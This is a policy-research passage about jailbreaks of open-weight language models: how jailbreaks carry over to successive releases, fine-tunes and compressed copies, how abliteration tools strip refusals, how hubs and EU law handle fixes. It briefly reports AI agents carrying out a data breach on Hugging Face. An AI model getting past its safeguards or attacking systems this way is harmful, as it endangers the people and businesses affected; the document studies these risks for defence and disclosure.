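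The same distinction may explain a report in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking. The forum users may have had better jailbreaks than the public ones CAISI tried, or they may have just left out the malicious purpose and called it a jailbreak when the model complied.

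| Model and task | Plain request | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, several kinds of serious harm (FAR.AI) | Always refused | Gave way 98–100% of the time |
| GLM-5.2, openly malicious cyber requests (CAISI) | Mostly refused | Mostly refused |
| GLM-5.2, building exploits (CAISI) | Never refused | Not needed |
| Kimi K3, building exploits (UK AISI and CAISI) | Attempted the tasks | Not reported |

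There is no jailbreak to report for the exploit-building tasks. Z.ai or Moonshot would first have to decide that their models should refuse such work, and security researchers who use the models to test their own systems might object.

### The same jailbreak on the next release

Trying the same jailbreaks on successive versions of a model would give the most direct evidence that reports lead to repairs, but such tests are rare. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, published one in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 and tried it unchanged on its successor, V4 Pro. The attack took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded on every request they tested, including those about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Two other methods, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

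V4 Pro had refused all the same requests when the researchers made them without the jailbreak, so DeepSeek had trained it to recognise the subjects. DeepSeek had either not trained the model against this jailbreak or tried and failed. The jailbreak worked even though the researchers used DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have added a filter without changing the weights.

The test is limited evidence about reporting because Struppek and colleagues don't say whether anyone had sent the jailbreak to DeepSeek, and they give no success rate for V3.2 under the same conditions. The test does show that a public post was not enough to get the problem fixed. FAR.AI's policy is to report flaws to developers when they can patch them and to share unpatchable flaws more widely. It considers flaws in released weights unpatchable.

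Earlier results on DeepSeek's models were similar. In early 2025, SecurityWeek reported that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks that other developers had addressed long before. CAISI reported its 94% figure for R1-0528 later that year, and FAR.AI's results for V4 Pro followed. The testers used different attacks and judges, so nobody can calculate a trend from these figures, but they show little sign of improvement.

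In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never succeeded against protected Claude models. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 fairly resistant two months earlier, but the two teams used different tests, and Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. To find out whether Z.ai's safeguards became worse, someone would have to run the same attacks on both versions.

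There is better evidence that safeguards can improve overall between releases. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. That comparison concerns the models with the strongest safeguards, and it doesn't show that reports of particular jailbreaks caused the improvement. Effort is still a useful measure, because two models may both be jailbroken eventually, even if one takes minutes and the other takes days.

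A test that could connect reports with repairs would need several things:

- a set of jailbreaks with a record of when the developer received each one
- a comparable set that nobody had reported or published
- the exact weights of the releases before and after the reports, with the same settings, system prompt and judge
- repeated attempts at varied requests, and reworded versions of each jailbreak
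- plain harmful requests and harmless ones, to detect a model that never refused or one that now refuses everything

Testing the unreported jailbreaks helps separate the effect of a repair from general progress. Suppose the reported jailbreaks fall from 60% success on the old version to 10% on the new one, while the unreported ones fall from 60% to 50%. General progress would account for about 10 points, and the other 40 would probably be due to the reports. If reworded versions of the reported jailbreaks still worked 50% of the time, the developer would only have taught the model to recognise particular prompts.

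Downloaded weights don't change, so researchers could repeat the comparison years later. They mainly lack the dates of the reports, which developers and services such as 0DIN could supply.

### "Discovered and remediated"

These results can partly test the claim in the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies, including OpenAI, among its signatories by 2 August. Many of the signatories release, host or sell services for open-weight models, so they would lose business if governments restricted these models.

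There is good evidence that open weights help people find jailbreaks. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, without using Z.ai's service. Other teams can run the same file to check CAISI's findings, although they would need to write their own requests because CAISI keeps its test private. Open weights are not essential for finding jailbreaks, since FAR.AI needed only DeepSeek's hosted service and researchers regularly find them in closed models.

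Outside teams also fix vulnerabilities, as Sangfor did when it built a guard on Alibaba's Qwen3. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that people who depend on a model should be able to understand and secure it.

The letter acknowledges that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" once released, and the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* objects to the letter on the same ground. Above all, the letter lacks evidence that developers fix vulnerabilities in their next releases. GLM-5.2's resistance to public jailbreaks may mean that Z.ai trained it on them. But GLM-4.5-Air already had one of the lowest single-message jailbreak rates in Cisco's study, so Z.ai's models may have been relatively resistant before. In the one direct test across releases, a prompt written for the old model jailbroke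 the new one very easily.

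## Old versions, modified copies and abandoned models

When a developer trains a jailbreak out of its next release, people can still use the previous release and everything others have built from it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker trained, compressed or merged another model's weights. Copying only the architecture or code doesn't count. This definition suits jailbreaks because the effects of refusal training, including its gaps, are stored in the weights.

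### One family on Hugging Face

Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024. The base model continues whatever text it receives. Meta trained it further to make an official chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which follows instructions but refuses some. Other people have fine-tuned, merged and compressed both models.

Hugging Face shows these relationships in a "model tree" on each model's page. The figures below come from the pages for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and three derivatives: basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, alamios's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF-f16* and tensorblock's *meta-llama-3.1-8b-GGUF*.

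| Part of the family | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,566,554 downloads in a month | July 2026 |
| Fine-tunes of the official chat version | 2,831 uploads | July 2026 |
| Compressed or converted copies of the official chat version | 302 uploads | March 2025 |
| One set of compressed copies of the base model | 61 downloads in a month | August 2026 |

A fix to the official chat version would therefore have to reach at least 3,133 separate uploads (2,831 + 302). The number is probably higher, because the count of compressed copies is old and the sum leaves out merges, which the hub lists separately. The categories are also unreliable. For example, the tree lists basecompute's upload as a fine-tune, but it contains only compressed copies for Apple computers.

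The sum also leaves out derivatives of derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, describes an IBM model with 146 derivatives. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 were made from other derivatives.

None of these uploads changes when the original does. If Meta replaced the weights in its own repository, a program that loads the model from there by name could pick up the new file the next time it started. But SillyTilly's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, a complete copy under another account with its own file history, would stay the same, as would copies outside the hub. Ollama's *qwen2.5:7b-instruct*, a compressed version of an Alibaba model with its own system prompt and chat template, had gone about a year without a change by June 2026.

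Each extra generation makes it less likely that a fix will arrive. *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, a fine-tune of Alibaba's chat model by an account called githubear, has an empty model card and four downloads a month, yet someone has made a compressed copy of it. For a repair of Alibaba's chat model to reach that copy, githubear would have to repeat the fine-tuning and the other person would have to repeat the compression. If a share *f* of makers rebuild their models after a fix, and they decide independently, the share of models reached *k* generations down is

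share reached = *f*ᵏ

As a hypothetical example, if one in five developers adopted a fix from the model they had modified, the fix would reach 20% of direct derivatives and 4% of the models derived from those.

Old versions also stay popular. People and automated systems were still downloading Meta's base model more than 1.5 million times a month two years after its release. The Qwen2.5-7B base model, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2024, had 683,940 monthly downloads in August 2026. The team advises against using it for conversation and suggests training it further, so some of these downloads probably led to new derivatives. The figures don't show how long anyone keeps a copy, since one operator may download the same file many times and another may run a single download for years.

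### Jailbreaks that carry over

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tunes inherit jailbreaks. They fine-tuned eight official chat models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each on five harmless datasets covering general instructions, mathematics and programming. They then developed jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on each original model and tried them on its fine-tunes.

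With a standard automated method, between 9% and 40% of the jailbreaks worked on both the original and the fine-tune, depending on the model. When the researchers optimised the prompts to carry over, 63% to 89% worked on both. The lower figures understate how much vulnerability a fine-tune inherits, because some of the jailbreaks also failed on the original. Jailbreaks developed on the original also carried over to the fine-tune better than those developed on unrelated models.

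Compression made little difference. For one fine-tune of Llama 3 8B, 77% of the optimised jailbreaks worked at normal precision, 77% in a 4-bit copy and 83% in an 8-bit copy. Tan and colleagues made all the fine-tunes themselves, mostly from models that are now old, so derivatives on the hub may behave differently.

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged models built on the same base model can share a jailbreak, even when every model that went into them had safety training. The jailbreaks transferred much less well to merged models built on a different base.

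Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer an explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over to a second model if it is strong on the first and if the two models represent the same text in similar ways internally. A fine-tune's representations usually stay close to its parent's. Those of two models trained separately may not, which fits the earlier finding that identically trained models can fail on different jailbreaks. A jailbreak advisory should therefore assume that derivatives are vulnerable until someone has tested them.

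### Refusals lost in fine-tuning

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a case in which the training data were school mathematics problems. According to *DataShield* (2026), such fine-tuning makes a model more compliant in general but doesn't damage its ability to recognise a harmful request. Makers of assistants often want this general compliance.

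Most such experiments use fine-tunes that the researchers made themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models, chose well-documented ones by hand, and compared those from two families with the official chat version. They measured how often harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections succeeded, and how often the models refused harmless requests. The table shows the percentage-point change from the official version for five of the derivatives.

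| Derivative | Family | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama 3.2 1B | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| code-instruct | Llama 3.2 1B | +3.1 | −12.6 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama 3.2 1B | −6.2 | +0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3 1.7B | +13.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen3 1.7B | −18.5 | +29.7 |

On average, attacks succeeded 4.9 points more often against the eight Llama models than against the official version. The eight include Meta's base model, which never had the chat version's refusal training, and an abliterated copy. Without these two, the increase is 3.3 points. The four Qwen derivatives were slightly safer than the original on average, partly because one of them refused so many requests.

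The spread matters more to an operator than the averages. Vikhr-Instruct and Aegis-SFT-DPO descend from the same model, but their attack success rates differ by about 20 points. Han and Takahashi found that model cards were no substitute for testing. Their sample favours well-documented models, so it provides little evidence about uploads like githubear's.

They also made one add-on patch for each model family, so each derivative doesn't have to be retrained. The Llama patch lowered attack success against Llama derivatives by about 8.5 points on average.

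### Refusals changed by compression

Many people who run a model on a laptop use a 4-bit copy, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values and is about a quarter of the original's size. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared such copies of three small models with the originals and registered the main tests in advance.

Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% after 4-bit compression. The compressed version also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 3B's rate of harmful output rose from 18.0% to 24.2% after compression. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change.

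Kaya then altered the original weights by the same overall amount but in random patterns. Individual patterns moved the results by a few points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. The changes in refusal therefore came from the particular rounding errors in each copy, and the number of bits doesn't predict them. Q4_K_M, a different compression method common in programs for home computers, had no clear effect on either Llama or Qwen2.5. Kaya also cites an audit in which other methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, but Q4_K_M never changed them by more than three.

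Ollama's copy of Qwen2.5 7B uses Q4_K_M, which is somewhat reassuring, although Kaya tested smaller models. Uploaders rarely tell operators how compression affects refusals. tensorblock's page lists the size and quality loss of its compressed files, but a description such as "extremely low quality loss" could be accurate even if the file refuses less often than the original.

### Finding a model's relatives

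Warning the makers of a model's derivatives requires knowing which models those are. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent model and that more than half had no model card. At the time, the hub held over 1.5 million models and was gaining more than 100,000 a month. *modelDNA* (2026) puts the total at 2.9 million by July 2026 and describes the field for naming a parent as optional, unverified and often absent.

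Unsloth's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct* is an example of a model with a useful entry in the parent field. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, re-uploaded Meta's chat model and listed Meta's repository as the parent, so a search for derivatives of that repository will find Unsloth's copy. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand, but this is slow because there are so many new models.

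Researchers can also compare the weights themselves. modelDNA takes a sample of each model's weights as a fingerprint and checks how closely two fingerprints match. It can also estimate what went into a merge. In the simplest case, a merge is a weighted average of its parents:

merged weights ≈ *a* × parent A + *b* × parent B

The software looks for the shares of parents A and B, *a* and *b*, that best reproduce the merged weights. Suppose two sampled weights are 0.2 and 0.6 in parent A, 0.4 and 0.2 in parent B, and 0.25 and 0.50 in the merge. Shares of 75% for A and 25% for B reproduce both merged weights exactly. Real fingerprints contain many more weights and rarely fit perfectly.

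A hub could use this method to find unlabelled derivatives of a model with a known jailbreak. modelDNA gives more weight to avoiding false accusations than to finding every relative, which makes sense if the result is a public claim that someone copied a model. If the hub is sending a private warning, a few false alarms would do less harm than missing hundreds of vulnerable models.

### What package managers do

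Software developers face a similar problem with shared libraries and handle it with package managers such as npm. A project lists the libraries it uses, and a lock file records the exact version of each. When someone publishes a security advisory, a service such as GitHub's Dependabot compares the affected versions with these files, alerts the project's owner and can propose an update.

Models have some of the same parts.

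| Function | What exists for models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of dependencies | Hugging Face's parent field | Nobody has to fill it in or check it |
| Exact version | Every change to a repository gets its own identifier | The parent field names a repository, not a version |
| Signed files | A model-signing standard from OpenSSF, released in 2025 | A signature shows who published a file, not how it responds to jailbreaks |
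| Bill of materials | The CycloneDX and SPDX formats can describe models and their training data | Uploaders don't have to supply one |
| Deprecation notice | An optional field that links a model's page to a newer version | People who already have the file may never revisit the page |
| Security alerts | Automatic messages when a chosen repository changes | No link between known jailbreaks and affected derivatives |

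Some makers record the missing details voluntarily. The page by alamios, for example, gives the version of the conversion software and the exact snapshot of Meta's model that alamios started from. A person can work out from this whether the copy predates a fix, but software would have more trouble because the information is in ordinary text instead of a standard field.

Better records would also help less for models than for software libraries, because someone who gets an alert about their fine-tuned model still needs the money and the original training data to repeat the fine-tuning.

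### A correction that did spread

A chat template is much easier to replace than weights. In January 2025, soon after Microsoft published its Phi-4 model on Hugging Face, Unsloth reported that the template could start a new reply when none was requested, and that some end-of-text settings were wrong. Unsloth uploaded corrected copies, including compressed ones, and Microsoft adopted the corrections in its own repository.

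This fix had advantages that a jailbreak fix usually lacks. It involved small text files and settings, so nobody had to retrain the model. Users wanted it because the mistakes could make the model's replies worse. A company that many people already relied on for copies of the model did the conversion for them. But compressed files often contain their own copy of the template, so anyone who had downloaded one before the correction had to download it again or change the template by hand.

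A developer could distribute a safer default system prompt the same way. The furniture shop might get it just by downloading the latest copy from a re-uploader it trusts.

### Weights without an owner

A fix also needs someone to make it. For some models there is nobody to do so, and these unowned weights fall into three groups:

- *Orphaned models*, whose developer has dissolved or moved on to other work.
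- *Anonymous uploads*, whose maker nobody can identify or reach.
- *Disclaimed derivatives*, whose maker is known but accepts no responsibility for how the model behaves.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, was orphaned in August 2024 when Runway deleted its widely used copy from Hugging Face. Programs that loaded the model from that address stopped working, and users switched to a mirror described on its page as unaffiliated with Runway. The mirror contains the same weights, so it would also have kept any flaw in them. A volunteer who takes over a model would need to accept reports, test them and publish repaired versions as well as store the model, and few people have the resources to do this for a large model.

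When a fine-tune is uploaded anonymously, the base model's developer is often best placed to act. Alibaba can't repair githubear's fine-tune, but it could announce that a jailbreak affects Qwen2.5 and probably its derivatives. Someone who found the fine-tune through its model tree would then have a reason to test it. The hub can post a message on the model's page or contact the account's owner, for whom it may have a private email address. A volunteer can publish a repaired copy under another name, but without the training data they would have to edit the existing weights or add a patch.

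Disclaimers are hard to avoid because standard licences include them. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen2.5 7B and githubear's fine-tune, supplies the work "as is", without a warranty. A maker can still repair a model after disclaiming legal responsibility for it, as maintainers of open-source software routinely do. Meta tells developers that they are in charge of tailoring safety to their own use and should test the model before deploying it. If the maker of a derivative tells its users the same, this work falls to the operator, who is often the least able to do it.

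Hosts can act in all three cases without waiting for an owner. A host that serves an abandoned model can put a guard in front of it or stop offering it, and either measure applies to every customer at once. But few derivatives have a host. None of Hugging Face's partner companies serves basecompute's or githubear's models, according to the models' pages on the hub.

### The hub's powers and its ownership

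Hugging Face can delete a model, restrict who may download it or attach a notice to its page. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. It uses these powers sparingly and hosts many abliterated models. Deletion would also be a crude response to a jailbreak, since almost every model is vulnerable to one and people would keep using existing copies.

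The hub also scans uploads for malicious code. On the page for SillyTilly's copy of Llama, the word "Safe" appears beside each file. An operator could easily misread this label, because the scan does not test what the model will say. If the hub ran a few public jailbreak probes on popular models and showed the results beside the scan, operators would have a rough warning, even for models whose makers had disappeared.

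Some developers, including Meta, require contact details before people can download a model from their official page. Meta therefore has a list of people it could send an advisory to, but the list doesn't include anyone who got the model only from an unrestricted re-upload.

Hugging Face has also offered a repair to many owners at once. It ran a bot that converted models from an old file format, which could carry malicious code, to a safer one, and sent each repository's owner the new file to accept or reject. The hub could send a corrected chat template or a missing parent field in the same way. But it would have to protect such a service well, because in 2024 HiddenLayer showed that attackers could have hijacked the conversion bot and sent harmful files in its name.

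On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs the hub, for about $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The Indian Express expects competition authorities in the United States and Europe to examine it (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026).

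Huang, who co-wrote the open letter on open weights, promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that users won't need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would own the site where the makers of most derivatives could be reached, and it already helps maintain garak, so it would be well placed to test models on the hub and notify their owners. But because Nvidia also releases open-weight models, developers of competing models might reasonably want someone independent to decide which models receive a public warning.

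### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires them to accept jailbreak reports or fix jailbreaks.

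The first two duties don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence with public weights. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence doesn't qualify if it restricts use above a certain number of users. Qwen2.5 7B, which is under Apache 2.0, should qualify. Llama 3.1 probably doesn't, because under its licence, companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for separate permission.

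Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption doesn't remove them. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate, which the guidelines also use, is six calculations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so

8B version: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³

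405B version: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

Only the largest version is above the threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A recital lists "circumvention of safety measures", which describes a jailbreak well, among the things that protection against misuse should take into account. The Commission's voluntary code of practice also calls for safeguards that resist jailbreaking. But a jailbreak that a researcher finds in testing isn't a serious incident, because the Act reserves that term for events that lead to harm such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

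Almost no one who modifies a model has duties under these rules. According to the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is about 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. Fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens, a large amount for a hobbyist, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, or one ten-thousandth of that. Even a company that exceeded the limit would be responsible only for its modification.

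### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold or supplied commercially. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of it, further details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most of the Act's other duties, including those on handling vulnerabilities, start in December 2027.

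It's uncertain whether a file of weights counts as a product under the Act, which defines software as computer code. Weights are numbers that need code to run. A commercial chatbot that includes a model is clearly software, so its manufacturer can't ignore a flaw just because it is in the weights.

A jailbreak also has to meet the Act's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent run an attacker's code on a company's computer would almost certainly qualify. It is more doubtful that getting a model to produce dangerous instructions would be enough, although EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include harm to people who don't use the system.

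Even then, the manufacturer must report a vulnerability only if a malicious actor has exploited it "in a system without permission of the system owner". A stranger who jailbreaks the furniture shop's chatbot may meet this test, and the company that sold the shop the software might have to report it. Someone who jailbreaks a model on their own laptop has the owner's permission, so the manufacturer does not have to report it under this rule, however dangerous the output.

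The Act also leaves out most of the people who could repair abandoned weights. A hobbyist who shares a derivative noncommercially has no duties under it, and under one of its recitals, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it. From December 2027, a manufacturer will have to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it stops operating. If the law turns out to cover weights, users of a commercial model would at least learn that it was about to lose its maintainer.

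## Public tools that remove a model's refusals

People who modify a model sometimes weaken its refusals, either by accident or on purpose. Abliteration, a deliberate method, changes the weights that lead a model to refuse and is meant to leave its other abilities intact. Free software now automates the work, so people without specialist knowledge can do it themselves. They can also download a copy that someone else has altered.

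Abliteration relies on the freedom to change a model's weights, which open release gives everyone. A hospital that adapts a model to its paperwork relies on the same freedom. This makes abliteration different from an ordinary vulnerability, since nothing in the model has malfunctioned. A software advisory can name the versions that contain a bug and the first version without it, but an advisory about abliteration would have to list practically every open-weight model and add new ones as they came out.

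Google calls abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times story carried by The Irish Times. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested altered models together. Alice did not notify Meta, Google or GitHub before sharing its findings. Notice would have given GitHub, which hosts the code of a popular removal tool, time to consider its response, but Meta and Google had no faulty component to repair.

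### How many altered models there are

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models outnumbered models whose makers had removed the safeguards by other methods.

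*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) cites a figure from the publication Transformer of more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face labeled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. These were only about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models then on the site, but anyone who wants a popular model without its refusals needs only one working copy.

The last label comes from Heretic, the best-known removal tool. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer who died in November 2026, created it. He told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The newspaper did not confirm these figures, but it ran Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes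 without specialist hardware. HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* reports that Weidmann later claimed more than 100 million downloads from Hugging Face alone.

Thirteen million downloads is an average of about 3,700 per model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model would reach 13 million in roughly eight months at its July 2026 rate. Download counts don't show how many people have a copy, whether anyone ran the model, or whether they asked it for malware, pornography or help with a novel.

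### Whether withholding a jailbreak still helps

Public tools that remove refusals support an argument against keeping jailbreaks of open-weight models secret. Anyone who wants forbidden output can download a copy that doesn't refuse, so a jailbreak gives them nothing new. On this view, secrecy protects nobody and keeps useful information from operators and researchers. The argument is about marginal risk, the harm that publishing a jailbreak adds beyond what people could already do.

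There is a strong argument that publishing a jailbreak gives little extra help to people who run a model privately. If 100 people want dangerous output from a particular model and 90 of them can already get a copy with its refusals removed, the jailbreak can help at most the other ten. That number should fall, because downloading an altered copy is about as easy as downloading the original. People without suitable hardware can pay for access instead. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to altered models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser.

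The timing also supports the argument, because an embargo on a jailbreak for a new model may start after an altered copy is already circulating. CERT/CC kept two jailbreaks private for up to 50 days in 2025, whereas Weidmann claimed to need 90 minutes to remove Gemma 4's refusals.

A jailbreak could still have some value to a private user if the altered copies of a model are poor. The maker of one altered GLM-5.3 claims that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Careless changes to the weights can also damage a model's general abilities, while a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged. But CAISI found that jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. On balance, a finder who knows that good altered copies exist has little reason to withhold a jailbreak for the sake of private users.

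The argument fails for the furniture shop's chatbot, because a stranger can't replace the shop's copy with an altered one. This matters most if the chatbot can issue refunds or look up orders. An altered copy on the attacker's laptop has no connection to the shop's accounts, so the 6,000 altered models don't help with this attack. The attacker needs an input that works on the shop's own copy, and a published jailbreak may help a great deal.

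It also fails if the jailbreak works on closed models, because abliteration requires access to the weights, which outsiders don't have. Even if open-weight models are less than a year behind, the gap can matter in cyber security, where the newest closed models have begun to write working exploits as well as find vulnerabilities. Someone with an older open model that refuses nothing might still gain from a jailbreak for a newer closed one.

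| Who would use the jailbreak | Would an altered copy do instead? | What a delay can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Someone running the model privately | Usually | Very little |
| A stranger attacking a business's chatbot | Only for text the stranger could produce elsewhere | Time for hosts and businesses to add a filter |
| A user of a closed model with the same weakness | Only if a less capable model is good enough | Time for the closed model's developer to respond |

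A finder often won't know which of these people will use the jailbreak, and publishing makes it available to all of them. Before relying on the argument, the finder should at least try the jailbreak on some closed models and check whether businesses use the open one to serve the public. If the jailbreak fails on the closed models and businesses don't use the open one this way, there is a good case for publishing promptly.

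### Why people want unrestricted models

Weidmann objected to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He told NPR that this "creates a stifling intellectual climate", and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, the existing power structure would become permanent. He compared AI to a search engine and saw criminal use as a consequence of AI being a tool. According to Newsbomb's *«Η μάχη για την ελευθερία της σκέψης»*, he warned in his last GitHub post, published two days before his death, that control of AI models could become a question of freedom of thought.

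His worry about concentrated control is reasonable. Releasing weights only partly addresses it, because a model that refuses still applies its developer's rules even when it runs on a private machine. His comparison with a search engine is less convincing. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully encourage a user who mentions building a bomb. Hunter was more worried about this encouragement than about the information itself, particularly for people with no other social connection.

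Security researchers have a more practical case for models without refusals, because they want to reproduce what an attacker would do and ordinary models often refuse to help. Abliteration.ai makes this argument for its service. SC Media reports that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, also accepts that the models have legitimate uses, such as catching criminals. Hunter suggests that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots.

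Defenders often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, after which a closed model's safeguards hindered the company's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*, the company instead analysed a record of more than 17,000 actions with GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house. But nothing in the article suggests that this copy had its refusals removed, and the ordinary GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks. The incident is therefore good evidence that defenders need permissive models they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need every refusal removed.

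The incident also shows the risk of guessing which models attackers use. Hugging Face thought the attacker's model might be a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one, before OpenAI's agents turned out to be responsible.

Officials and safety groups fear that altered models will help people who previously lacked the skill to do harm. NCITE demonstrated some of these models to members of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, said afterwards that people could use such software to "build weapons of mass destruction". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

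The public evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack, and that a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another member who wanted to make scam calls. These posts show interest from dangerous people, but not how much the models helped them. Weidmann said that most of the demand came from legitimate research, but nobody has measured that either, because nobody can observe how people use the software.

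Catherine Flick, a professor who studies ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't justify the risk, since nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, would like something between full developer control and removing almost every restriction, so that users could customise a model without losing all its safeguards. That would suit most of the security work described here, but it wouldn't satisfy Weidmann's objection unless users, not the developer, chose which safeguards remained.

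### What hubs and code repositories allow

Hugging Face's content policy bans models meant to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose maker advertised it for offensive cyber operations. As 何 reports, the maker's other models stayed up, including some labelled "unrestricted" and "abliterated". Another developer's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up, though its page claimed it had produced ransomware and password-cracking tools in tests.

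Hugging Face seems to judge a model mainly by its advertised purpose. This rule is workable for a site that can't test every upload, and it spares models that security researchers use. However, a maker can avoid removal by describing the same weights more discreetly. The October removal is also hard to reconcile with the page that advertised ransomware, unless Hugging Face had not reviewed that page. Casper and colleagues observe that hubs can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

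A study of image tools suggests that the difficulty extends beyond downloads. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes tests by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of people who haven't consented, but seven of the nine popular image editors that the group tried on the site undressed an AI-generated woman in a test picture. Only 3% of the tools it audited moderated their output. These tools run in Hugging Face's own cloud service, so the company could require a filter, which it can't do for an altered model that someone runs at home.

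GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that people could use to develop malware or exploits, because such code has educational value and helps the security community. Heretic has been available on GitHub under these rules. In November 2026, Weidmann archived the project and left further development to the open-source community.

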